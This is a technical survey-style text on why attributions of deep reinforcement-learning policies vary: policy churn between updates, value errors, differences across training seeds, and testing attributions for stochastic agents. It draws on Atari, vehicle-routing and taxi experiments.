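For an agent that always takes its top action, the change in policy at a given state is 1 if the top action switches and 0 if it doesn't. The average over states from the replay buffer, the store of past experience that the agent learns from, is therefore the fraction of those states where the top action switches. Across 15 Atari games, a single update switched the top action in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN, a variant of DQN, and in about 6 per cent for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. This switching is called policy churn. A DoubleDQN update uses only 32 recorded transitions, so nearly all the switches happened in states that the update did not use.

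Churn continues after the agent has stopped improving. Late in training on Pong, each update still switched the top action in about 5 per cent of states, although the score had levelled off, probably at its maximum. At a rate of 10 per cent, an agent that makes ten million updates switches its top action about a million times in each state. By comparison, when Schaul and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits, its label for the average image changed about ten times during all of training.

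An explanation of the top action can therefore go out of date within seconds. DoubleDQN makes one update for every 16 frames of play, so at 60 frames per second, eight updates take about two seconds. If each update changed the top action in a new random 9 per cent of states, 53 per cent of states would see at least one switch in that time. The real figure is probably lower, because churn is more common where the best two actions have similar estimated values, and the same states may switch repeatedly.

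### Where churn comes from

A network uses the same weights in every state, so an update for one state changes the output in others. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, approximate the change in a state $\bar s$ after an update for another state $s$ as

$$\pi_{\phi'}(\bar s) - \pi_\phi(\bar s) \approx k(\bar s, s)\,g(s), \qquad k(\bar s, s) = \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(\bar s)^{\top}\,\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s).$$

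Here $\phi$ stands for the weights, and $g(s)$ is the direction and size of the change the update is meant to make in state $s$. The factor $k$ is large when the outputs in the two states depend on the same weights in similar ways. A policy stored as a table, with separate entries for each state, has $k = 0$ for any two different states, so it has no churn of this kind.

Schaul and colleagues tested several other explanations for churn. It stayed high when they trained on data from a fixed policy, so the agent's changing experience was not the main cause. It also stayed high when they offered the full set of joystick commands in every game, and most switches were between commands with different effects. It fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. They concluded that churn probably needs both a network in which every update can affect every state and a very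 noisy learning process.

They expected less churn from algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, because probabilities change more smoothly than the top action does. But Tang and Berseth found clear churn in PPO, in TD3, and in SAC, which learns a stochastic policy with an entropy bonus. PPO discourages large steps by clipping, which removes the incentive to change a sampled action's probability by more than a set fraction. Clipping applies only to states in the current batch, so in other states, including ones from earlier batches, the probability can move outside the permitted range undetected.

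Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states at each update and penalises changes in the network's output on those states. It reduced churn and usually raised scores. For PPO with networks four times the usual width, it raised the mean return on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, from 3,014 to 4,917. Steadier outputs should also make Shapley attributions steadier, but Tang and Berseth didn't compute any.

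Suppressing churn only to get steadier explanations could make the agent worse. Schaul and colleagues found that DoubleDQN still learned well in many games without added random actions, because its constantly changing policy made it try different things. When they removed the random actions and also had the agent act with a copy of the network that was updated only occasionally, performance collapsed in most games.

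### Value errors, opponents and drift

Churn is fast and mostly aimless. Other processes can push a policy in a consistent direction for a long time, or around in circles.

One is bootstrapping, in which an agent updates its value estimates using its other estimates. Deep Q-learning moves its estimate for action $a$ in state $s$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $s'$ the next state. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these updates can keep raising an estimate. A reward raises the estimate for $a$ in $s$. Because the network treats similar states alike, the estimate for $a$ in $s'$ rises too, so $a$ becomes the action with the highest estimate there and raises the next target. If the agent replayed one such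 transition forever, the estimate would approach $r/(1-\gamma)$. With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100, even if the agent can only collect the reward once.

Value errors can change the policy even when they average out to zero. They can make the worse of two actions with similar values look better, just as small errors can put two similar credits in the wrong order. The agent then acts on the mistaken estimate, which changes the experience it learns from. Chen and colleagues count this as a separate source of instability. Churn doesn't require bootstrapping, though. Schaul and colleagues measured a similar amount of churn when they trained the network on returns the agent had actually received.

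An opponent that learns can keep an agent's policy changing even without noise. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors and observes its opponent's last move. The opponent starts by repeating its moves, so the agent learns to play paper after rock. The opponent then learns to follow rock with scissors, and the agent switches to rock. The opponent switches to paper, the agent switches to scissors, and the opponent goes back to repeating rock. If the same happens after the other two moves, the agent cycles through three policies forever.

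Suppose the opponent's last move is rock, paper or scissors equally often. The agent's average probability of playing paper is one third under all three policies. When the last move is rock, it gets a credit of 2/3 for the agent playing paper under the first policy and −1/3 under each of the others. These credits average to zero, even though the last move determines the agent's move at every stage. An analyst who averaged attributions over a long period of learning would conclude that the agent ignores its opponent.

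A drifting environment has a similar effect because the agent has to keep learning to track it. Suppose a driverless vehicle estimates how long a route takes by updating $V \leftarrow V + \alpha(x - V)$ after each trip, where $x$ is the latest travel time and $\alpha$ is the step size. If travel times vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. If roadworks also make each trip $d$ minutes longer than the last, the estimate lags behind by $d(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ minutes on average.

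| Step size $\alpha$ | Standard deviation of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.23\,\sigma$ | $9\,d$ |
| 0.01 | $0.07\,\sigma$ | $99\,d$ |

A small step size reduces noise in the estimate but leaves it out of date, and a large one does the opposite. If two routes take about equally long, a noisy or outdated estimate can change the vehicle's preferred turn, which also changes the credits for that turn.

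### Small changes in the weights

Late in Pong training, the policy changed a lot but the score barely changed. A small change to the policy can also change the score a lot. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) measured how much one more update could change the return of trained PPO policies for four simulated robots. They started from the same weights each time, applied one update from a different small batch of data, and ran the resulting policy. The table gives the standard deviation of the return across these updates, averaged over ten training runs. The last column is for a modified PPO that predicts the whole distribution of returns and penalises states where extreme returns are likely.

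| Robot | PPO | Modified PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 |

The modification reduced the spread by 75 per cent for Walker2D but increased it by more than half for HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues measured returns, not attributions. Their result still matters for attributions of the return, because these must add up to the agent's return minus a baseline. If an update lowers the return by 800 and leaves the baseline unchanged, the attributions must fall by 800 in total.

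A developer therefore can't tell from a flat learning curve that the policy has stopped changing, or from a small weight update that its behaviour is nearly the same. The change in the policy's outputs is a better guide to whether an old attribution still holds.

### How far an attribution can move

For Shapley values there is a simple guarantee. Let $v$ be the characteristic function before a policy change and $v'$ the one after it, and suppose that no coalition value has moved by more than $e$. The contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $C$ is the difference between two such values, so it can't have moved by more than $2e$:

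$$\Big|\big[v'(C \cup \{i\}) - v'(C)\big] - \big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]\Big| \le 2e.$$

A Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions, with weights that add up to 1, so it can't have moved by more than $2e$ either. It moves by the full $2e$ only if every coalition value with the feature shifts by $e$ in one direction and every value without it shifts by $e$ in the opposite direction.

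The same limit applies to the gap between two features' credits, $\phi_i - \phi_j$, which determines their order in a ranking. Rearranging the Shapley formula shows that this gap is a weighted average of the differences $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{j\})$ over coalitions that contain neither feature. The weights again add up to 1, so the gap can't change by more than $2e$. If no coalition value has moved by more than 0.01, two features can swap places only if their credits were within 0.02 of each other.

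The guarantee requires $e$ to cover every input the characteristic function uses. With fixed background data and independent fill-in, $e$ is the largest change in the network's output over all combinations of known and filled-in features. Some of these combinations never occur, like the sign that reads "right, 2 miles", so training never corrects the output there and churn can change it freely. If the analyst takes new background data from the changed policy, coalition values can also change because the agent visits different states. When three in four passengers got out between the junctions, the baseline rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Here $e$ was 0.3, so the guarantee allowed each credit to move by up to 0.6, and each fell by 0.15.

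The limit's usefulness depends on the choice of target. If PPO's usual clip range of 0.2 held in every state, no action probability could change by more than 0.2 in one round of updates, and with fixed background data no credit could change by more than 0.4. That limit is loose, and it isn't guaranteed, because updates also change the policy in states outside the batch.

An explanation of the agent's top action uses a target that is 1 if the agent would take that action and 0 if it wouldn't. Suppose an update switches the top action in 10 per cent of the inputs behind each coalition value. In a state where the top action stays the same, no coalition value changes by more than 0.1, and no feature's credit changes by more than 0.2. In a state where the top action switches, the value with every feature known drops from 1 to 0, while the baseline changes by at most 0.1. The credits for the old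 action therefore fall by at least 0.9 in total. After such an update, most explanations change modestly, but about one in ten explains an action the agent would no longer take.

Gradient attributions have no such limit. Compare the functions

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ never differ by more than 0.01, so replacing one with the other could change a Shapley value by at most 0.02. But the slope of $f$ is 1 everywhere, while the slope of $g$ is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11. A policy could therefore change too little for anyone watching the agent to notice, and its gradient attribution could still grow elevenfold or change sign.

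Averaging the slope over a wider interval restores a limit on how much it can change. Over an interval of length $h$, the average slope is the difference between two outputs divided by $h$, so it can't change by more than $2e/h$. For $g$ and an interval of 0.1, this keeps the average slope between 0.8 and 1.2. But the attribution then no longer describes the policy at exactly one input. Trained networks are probably much smoother than $g$, but how much a typical update changes their gradients has to be measured.

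### Attributions at different stages of training

The published experiments compare checkpoints that are many updates apart. The simplest experiment, in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), compares two checkpoints of a controller for three air compressors, trained with PPO in a simulation of a tool factory's compressed-air system. The controller observes the air pressure, a forecast of demand for the next three steps, and the current level of each compressor. On a representative day of factory data, the trained controller used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed one.

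After only five training iterations, SHAP ranked the level of the first compressor as the most important feature, ahead of pressure and the forecast. For the trained agent, it ranked pressure highest. Bezold and colleagues attribute the early ranking to arbitrary patterns, noise or the network's initial weights, and conclude that attributions are informative only once the policy performs reasonably well. But SHAP may have described the early network faithfully, even though the ranking was implausible.

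The change in ranking was also smaller than it sounds. In the trained agent, the same compressor level still ranked above the first forecast value, though below pressure. A gradient method applied to that agent ranked the forecast above all three compressor levels, so the ranking depended on the method as well as the stage of training. The comparison covers a single early checkpoint in one of the four setups they tested. They also explained the sum of the three compressors' outputs, so a feature that moves work from one compressor to another without changing the total would get zero attribution.

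In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) trained a DQN agent on Taxi, a small grid game in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination, and compared individual decisions at 0, 50 and 100 per cent of training. Their method starts from one state, changes one feature by one step at a time, and collects all the states it can reach without the agent's action changing. It doesn't compute credits. The collected states form a region, and a large region means that the decision stays the same under many changes to the input. The search is exact, but it assumes a deterministic policy.

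In one state the taxi was next to a wall and in the same square as the passenger. The untrained agent tried to drive into the wall, and its region contained 9 states with no obvious connection. After both 50 and 100 per cent of training, the agent picked the passenger up, and the region shrank to 3 states that differed only in the destination, which doesn't affect whether a pickup is possible. In another state the taxi had to drive to the passenger. The half-trained agent went the wrong way, and its region contained 1 state because any single change to the input would have altered its action. The fully trained agent went the right way, and its region contained 125 states.

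Training thus made one decision more sensitive to the input and the other far less, so a developer couldn't use the size of the region or the stability of an attribution as a general sign that a policy has matured. The half-trained agent had already learned its final rule for the pickup but not for the drive, so different decisions can settle at different times. Elashkin and Grumberg report only these two Taxi states in detail, so it is unclear how typical they are.

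Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked attributions throughout training. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns) on four Atari games. Their main attribution method passes the network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels. They added up the shares of the pixels belonging to each object, such as the ball or paddle. Because they used the same 50 or so screens throughout, any change in the attributions had to come from the network's weights and not from the states the agent was visiting.

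In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. With all four algorithms, credit first shifted from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. Later, the share for the bricks climbed back to about 60 per cent in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 20 per cent in A2C and PPO agents. The learning curves did not reveal this difference, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached scores of around 400.

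To check whether the difference affected behaviour, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the wall and score display harmed none of them. This is good evidence that the attributions had identified something the agents relied on. The main results also held with three other attribution methods, two of them based on gradients.

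However, Beylier and colleagues computed these shares through the last hidden layer, not from the action probabilities. In A2C and PPO, that layer feeds both the policy and the value estimate. DQN and QR-DQN output only value estimates, which should depend on the remaining bricks because they show how many points are left to win. This difference in what the networks compute may explain part of the gap between the algorithms.

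Their curves are smooth averages over ten agents and dozens of screens. The curves show that attributions drift in a consistent way over millions of steps, but they could not reveal an attribution that jumped back and forth from one update to the next. None of these experiments computed attributions before and after a single update, so nobody knows how much of the churn in actions carries over to attributions.

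### Training the explainer alongside the agent

Recomputing explanations after every policy update during training is far too slow for most problems. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* proposes FastSVERL, a method that trains neural networks to produce the explanations and keeps training them as the policy changes.

It uses two networks. The first learns the characteristic function by predicting the policy's output from inputs with some features masked. The second takes a state and an action and estimates the credit for every feature. It learns by solving the KernelSHAP regression for all states at once instead of one by one. A final step spreads any remaining error equally over the features so that the credits add up correctly. After an update to the policy, both networks start from their previous weights, which should already be nearly right if the policy has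 changed little.

The experiment used Mastermind-222, the smallest version of the code-breaking game, because exact Shapley values are available for comparison. A DQN agent and the explainer trained together, with 1, 2, 10 or 50 explainer updates per agent update. At first, the error in explaining the agent's value predictions was low in every case, since an untrained agent's predictions hardly depend on the features and an untrained explainer outputs credits near zero. When the agent began to improve rapidly, the error spiked with 1 or 2 explainer updates per agent update but stayed relatively low with 10 or 50. Explanations of the agent's actions and returns showed the same pattern. In an even smaller grid world with two features, the ratio made little difference to the explanations of actions, whose error was already low.

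The formula for the vehicle's travel-time estimate shows why extra updates help. If the policy changes steadily and each explainer update closes 1 per cent of the gap to the current policy, an explainer updated once per policy update lags 99 policy updates behind. With 10 explainer updates per policy update, the lag falls to about 9.5 policy updates, and with 50 it falls to about 1.5.

Much of the data in such a system comes from older versions of the policy, which visited different states. FastSVERL therefore weights each recorded state $s_t$ by

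$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. In Mastermind-222, this lowered the error of the first network for a fixed final policy, though not to the level it reached with fresh data. The weights needed care. In the grid world, they made the error worse than no weights at all unless each batch's weights were rescaled to add up to 1, and limiting them to a range around 1 also reduced accuracy.

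These weights have a more basic limitation, because they compare what the two policies do in a state and not how often they get there. Suppose an early version of the driverless vehicle often took the wrong turn onto the ring road, and the current version never does. Both obey the sign on the ring road, so every recorded visit there has a weight of 1 and counts in full, although the current vehicle never visits it. In general, if the old policy gave every action some probability, the weights in any given state average

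$$\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} = 1.$$

With enough data, the weighting should therefore leave each state's share of the data unchanged. The formula doesn't explain why the weights helped in Mastermind-222. A full correction would multiply the ratios for every action on the way to a state, and the product of many such ratios varies enormously.

Keeping an explainer up to date also takes a lot of computation. DQN makes ten million updates on Atari, so its explainer would need 100 million at 10 explainer updates per agent update, and 500 million at 50. For a fixed agent in a version of Mastermind with 24 features, training both networks from scratch took about 1.8 million updates. If an Atari explainer needed a similar number, an analyst could train a new one for each of 20 checkpoints with under 40 million updates. Continuous training makes sense mainly when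 someone needs explanations at any moment. One version of FastSVERL drops the first network and instead uses the policy's output in one stored state that matches the known features. It roughly halved the training time, but only in tests on agents that had finished learning.

The joint training tests covered two small environments, with 53 and 7 states, and DQN agents that improved and then levelled off. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that PPO's smaller policy changes should be easier for the explainer to follow, but doesn't test this. It also doesn't test a learning opponent or a drifting environment, where the explainer would always lag behind the policy.

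A simpler way to explain a single past decision is to save the weights that produced it and explain those. DoubleDQN's network has 1.7 million weights, or about 7 megabytes at four bytes each. Saving it after each of ten million updates would take 68 terabytes, while saving every thousandth version would take 68 gigabytes. But with churn of several per cent per update, the nearest saved version might not choose the action an investigator wants to explain.

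## Why separate training runs give different explanations

Saving a checkpoint fixes which network an explanation describes, but that network comes from one training run. The run's random seed determined the starting weights and the random actions the agent tried, which affected the experience it learned from. An agent trained with the same settings and a different seed can earn the same return but have a different explanation.

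### Many solutions to the same task

Some training runs are equally successful but produce agents that behave differently. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025) compares agents that fly one spacecraft around another to inspect 99 points on it, with ten seeds per setup. Agents that observed only position and velocity inspected every point more than 75 per cent of the time and otherwise missed one, but they learned different flight paths. Agents that also observed the directions of the Sun and of the uninspected points learned more similar paths. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some seeds produced robots that insert a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on real hardware. Attributions for such agents must differ because the agents take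 different actions.

Policies from separate runs can also take the same actions while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this kind of multiplicity the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines a Rashomon set as models that learned from the same data and perform about equally well.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) tested the strictest case, in which the policies behave identically. They computed an optimal policy for a taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel, then trained 100 networks to copy it, each from a different seed. For each network, a program worked out every state the taxi could reach and the action it would take there. The results were identical for 82 of the 100 networks.

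Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten input features of each network by the size of their gradients. They list 21 of the 82 policies. Each of the 21 shares its ranking with at least one other policy, but together they still have nine different rankings. All nine start with a flag for the end of the episode, followed by the fuel level and the taxi's two coordinates in varying order, so the policies disagree less than the number of rankings suggests. These networks learned from identical data, whereas reinforcement-learning agents each gather their own, which could make their explanations differ more.

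The differences between the networks mattered when the task became longer. Five policies that were certain to complete five jobs had probabilities of 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94 of completing seven. Gross and colleagues didn't test whether the attributions could have predicted which policies would fail.

### Redundant inputs

The random seed can determine which feature gets the credit. Suppose a driverless vehicle has two sensors that always give the same reading, $x_1 = x_2$, and its score for braking is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Only the sum of the weights affects its behaviour, and training brings that sum to 2. Because the inputs are equal, each gradient update changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value throughout training.

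A run that starts with sensor weights of 0.3 and −0.1 ends with 1.2 and 0.8. A second run that starts with −0.5 and 0.7 ends with 0.4 and 1.6. Gradient attributions rank the first sensor higher in the first run and the second sensor higher in the second run, and both rankings are faithful. If the second sensor read zero, the vehicle from the first run would lose 40 per cent of its braking score and the vehicle from the second would lose 80 per cent. But neither attribution shows which sensor the task requires, because the task can be done with either one.

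Beylier and colleagues found a redundant input in a simulated arm that had to press one of four coloured buttons. They report that, when the buttons stayed in place, the agents relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision. When the buttons moved during training, the agents paid significantly more attention to them. The low attribution to vision in the original task reflected what those agents relied on, and didn't mean that looking at the buttons was useless.

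Whether two runs get different explanations can also depend on the attribution method. SVERL would give the 82 taxi policies identical credits for their chosen actions, because conditional fill-in can't distinguish policies that act alike in every state they visit.

When training runs disagree about which of two features gets more credit, any single ranking that puts one feature first contradicts at least one run. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove this in four lines in *The Attribution Impossibility* and checked the proof by computer. The analyst has to let the ranking vary between runs or declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68 per cent.

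How much the explanations disagree depends on the cues in the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 text classifiers that differed only in their seed. They kept equally accurate models, used only texts that all of these models labelled alike, and chose an explanation method with no randomness. When every text in one class contained the name "John" and every text in the other contained "James", the explanations from different models correlated almost perfectly. When a random word replaced "James", the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. The models now had to recognise the class by the absence of "John", but the method can assign importance only to words that are present. The same problem could arise with an agent that acts because something is missing from its surroundings.

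### Four seeds of a vehicle-routing solver

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (July 2026), Afifi measured this kind of disagreement in neural network policies that plan delivery routes by choosing one customer at a time from a set of 50. Each of the six variants combined one of three encoders (the part of the network that reads the problem) with one of two ways of handling constraints. The encoders were ATT, which is an attention encoder, and UniMP and UniMPMoE, which are graph encoders. The first way of handling constraints, a hard mask, removes every customer whose selection would break a rule, such as a delivery window. The second, recourse, lets the policy choose such customers during training, but it receives a penalty for doing so.

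For each variant, Afifi computed gradient attributions for four checkpoints from different seeds and compared all six pairs. The attributions can be summed by node (a customer or the depot) or by four families of features: capacity and demand, geometry, time windows, and the state of the route so far.

| Variant | Agreement on top node | Overlap of top three nodes | Agreement on dominant family |
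|---|---|---|---|
| ATT, hard mask | 0.504 | 0.514 | 0.985 |
| ATT, recourse | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.948 |
| UniMP, hard mask | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.808 |
| UniMP, recourse | 0.520 | 0.518 | 0.627 |
| UniMPMoE, hard mask | 0.509 | 0.521 | 0.894 |
| UniMPMoE, recourse | 0.504 | 0.516 | 0.631 |

The checkpoints agreed on the top node about half the time in every variant, far more than the roughly 2 per cent expected if each had picked one of the 51 nodes at random. They also agreed on the best alternative customer only about half the time, so they differed in how they ranked their options as well as in their attributions. Afifi doesn't state whether the checkpoints were partway through the same routes. If each built its own route, some of the disagreement came from comparing different states.

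Agreement on the dominant family was higher in every variant. Afifi's explanation is that many nodes have similar credits and many decisions are close, so small differences between runs can reorder the nodes without changing the broader account. The two-sensor vehicle suggests another reason, which is that a group's total stays the same when runs differ only in how they divide credit within the group. Its two runs split the credit differently between the sensors, but the total was 2 in both.

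Grouping features helps less when credit moves between groups. Afifi attributes the low agreement of about 0.63 to the graph encoders with recourse spreading their decisions over features of the route so far, which makes it less clear which group dominates.

Two runs can also agree often on which feature family matters most even if their attributions reveal nothing about particular decisions. If capacity and demand ranked first in 97 per cent of decisions in each run, the runs would agree at least 94 per cent of the time. An explanation that is stable across seeds can also change with the attribution method. For ATT, plain gradients gave the largest share of credit, about 60 per cent, to capacity and demand. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference input, gave the largest share to time windows.

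Coarse explanations were also fairly steady for Beylier and colleagues' Atari agents. In all four games, the share of credit given to each object was more similar between agents trained with the same algorithm than between agents trained with different ones. The separation between algorithms ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, where 1 means complete separation.

### RoSHAP: a distribution instead of a point

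If attributions vary, an analyst can report the whole distribution instead of one set of numbers. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, do this for supervised models. They draw rows from the dataset at random with replacement, train a new model on them, and compute SHAP values for the rows left out, about 37 per cent of the data. After many repetitions, each feature has a distribution of total credit, ignoring signs. They summarise it with the score

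$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j},$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of repetitions in which feature $j$ gets no credit, $m_j$ is the median of its nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all its totals. The score rewards features whose credit is large, steady and rarely zero.

In a simulation with 1,000 features, of which ten mattered, a single SHAP run assigned almost no importance to the strongest feature and ranked it 669th. RoSHAP with 1,000 repetitions ranked it first and placed eight of the ten in the top 12.

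RoSHAP resamples the training data, which also changes the rows to be explained. Xiang and colleagues kept the training seed fixed for their tabular models and left randomness in the model to future work. An agent that gathers its own experience has no fixed table of rows to resample, so the closest equivalent is to train it again, which changes both the seed and the experience.

The score can also understate the importance of redundant features. Suppose two sensors are interchangeable, and each run gives one of them a credit of 0.2 and the other 0. Each sensor gets the credit in half the runs. Each has a median of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its score is $0.5 \times 0.04/0.1 = 0.2$. A third feature with a median of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 1, although the two sensors together contribute twice as much in every run. Each sensor's distribution of credit would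 show two peaks, at 0 and 0.2.

### Separating the causes

A new training run usually changes the checkpoint, the background states and the explainer's random draws along with the seed. A nested design separates these causes by changing them one at a time. For one feature in one fixed state, write the attribution as

$$\phi_{rcbk} = \mu + R_r + C_{rc} + B_{rcb} + E_{rcbk},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $R$ the effect of the run, $C$ that of the checkpoint within the run, $B$ that of the background states and $E$ the explainer's own sampling noise. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) proves that, if such effects are independent and average to zero, their variances add up:

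$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_C^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2.$$

Here is an example with made-up numbers. An analyst wants to know how much credit the gap to the car in front gets for a vehicle's braking. She trains five agents from different seeds and takes four late checkpoints from each. For each checkpoint, she draws five fresh sets of background states and runs the explainer ten times on each set. The average credit across the resulting 1,000 attributions is 0.20.

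At each level, the analyst averages the attributions from the level below and measures how much those averages vary. Some of that variance comes from the level below. For example, the variance of averages over ten repetitions includes a tenth of the variance between repetitions. Subtracting this part gives the variance added by the new level. All variances in the table are in units of 0.0001.

| What changes | Variance of the averages | Leftover from the level below | Variance added | Share |
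|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the explainer's draws | 4.00 | – | 4 | 8% |
| Background states | 1.40 | 4.00/10 = 0.40 | 1 | 2% |
| Checkpoint | 9.28 | 1.40/5 = 0.28 | 9 | 18% |
| Seed | 38.32 | 9.28/4 = 2.32 | 36 | 72% |

The seed accounts for most of the variance, so running the explainer more often would hardly reduce the standard error of the average credit, which is $\sqrt{0.003832/5} = 0.028$. Treating the 1,000 attributions as independent would give about 0.002, which is 12 times too small. Just 20 attributions, one from each of 20 training runs, would lower the standard error to 0.016, though the extra training could take a lot of compute.

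Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds. If the run averages follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

Each background set should come from new episodes, because sets drawn from one recording can look too similar. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a similar problem with training data. Using subsamples of one batch instead of independent batches halved the measured standard deviation of an agent's performance, from 0.36 to 0.18, and hid the runs that failed almost completely. If each checkpoint supplies its own background states, the measured effects of checkpoint and seed include changes in where the agent goes. To isolate the effect of the weights, the analyst can repeat the analysis with the same sets for every agent, but should then estimate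 the effect of each set separately because the sets are no longer nested within runs. Checkpoints should be far apart, since neighbouring ones may be too similar to show how much the policy changes within a run.

No published experiment appears to have applied all four levels to an agent's attributions, and partial comparisons elsewhere disagree about which source of variation is largest. Hwang and colleagues varied the model's seed and the explainer's seed separately for tabular classifiers, and found that the model's seed generally caused more disagreement on small datasets and the explainer's seed more on large ones. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found that the model's seed had by far the larger effect for models of students in online courses. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, most of the variance in performance came from the batch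 of training data and from unexplained differences between runs, and the training seed accounted for at most 10 per cent.

### What an average over runs describes

An average over runs describes what a training procedure tends to produce. In the example with made-up numbers, a new run would typically give a credit within about 0.07 of the average, provided the credits cluster around a single value. The average is useful to a developer choosing sensors for agents that haven't been trained yet.

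Averaging explanations over independently trained models can also make them far more repeatable. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies models made of decision trees. When several features are correlated, the one that the first trees happen to use tends to keep most of the credit. On a breast cancer dataset, averaging raised the stability score of SHAP values from 0.376 for a single model to 0.925. Training one much larger model didn't help. On simulated data with strongly correlated features, it scored 0.938, compared with 0.958 for an ordinary model and about 0.977 for the average.

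Suppose half of all training runs produce a vehicle that relies entirely on the first of two redundant sensors, with credits of (1, 0), and the rest produce one that relies entirely on the second, with credits of (0, 1). Averaging the credits gives (0.5, 0.5), which describes a vehicle that uses both sensors equally, but no run produced one. If the first sensor failed, that vehicle would lose half its signal, whereas half of the real vehicles would lose all of theirs and the rest would lose none. It would be better to report the two groups separately, with the share of runs in each.

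A few training runs may not be enough to show whether an average effect is positive or negative. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures behavioural dependence in policies trained from three seeds with a reward for accuracy, and reports values of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110. Each was statistically significant against that run's own control tests, but their average is 0.029, with a standard error of 0.053. Each result may be correct for its own policy, but together they don't show whether the reward tends to make the dependence positive or negative.

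Developers often deploy the best of several runs, which may not be typical. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, for example, the policy chosen for real hardware is the one that succeeds most often when noise disturbs its actions. An explanation of that robot's behavior should be based on the deployed checkpoint. Comparing it with the discarded runs can show which parts of the explanation are specific to that checkpoint.

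## How to test an attribution when the agent acts at random

The correct attributions for a trained network are unknown, so researchers test attributions indirectly. They change what the agent observes, or build a copy of the agent, and compare behaviour. But a stochastic policy also behaves differently from run to run even when nothing has changed, so a test that ignores this randomness can reject a good attribution or accept a bad one.

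### Hiding the top-ranked features

The most common test is deletion. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual version, in which researchers remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. They can also remove the features it marks as unimportant, which should make little difference.

Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An analyst hides one feature and compares an action drawn before with one drawn after. The table shows three possible effects. The distance in the last column is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which Schaul and colleagues also used to measure policy churn.

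| Effect of hiding the feature | Probabilities afterwards | How often the drawn action differs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 62% | 0 |
| Swaps the top two actions | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 66% | 0.2 |
| Makes the agent certain | 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.5 |

Hiding an irrelevant feature appears to change the action 62 per cent of the time. Hiding the feature that swaps the top two actions raises this rate by only four percentage points, and the analyst would need about 1,150 pairs of draws per feature for that gap to reach two standard errors. Hiding the feature in the last row has the largest effect on the policy but changes the drawn action least often, so more draws would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong ranking.

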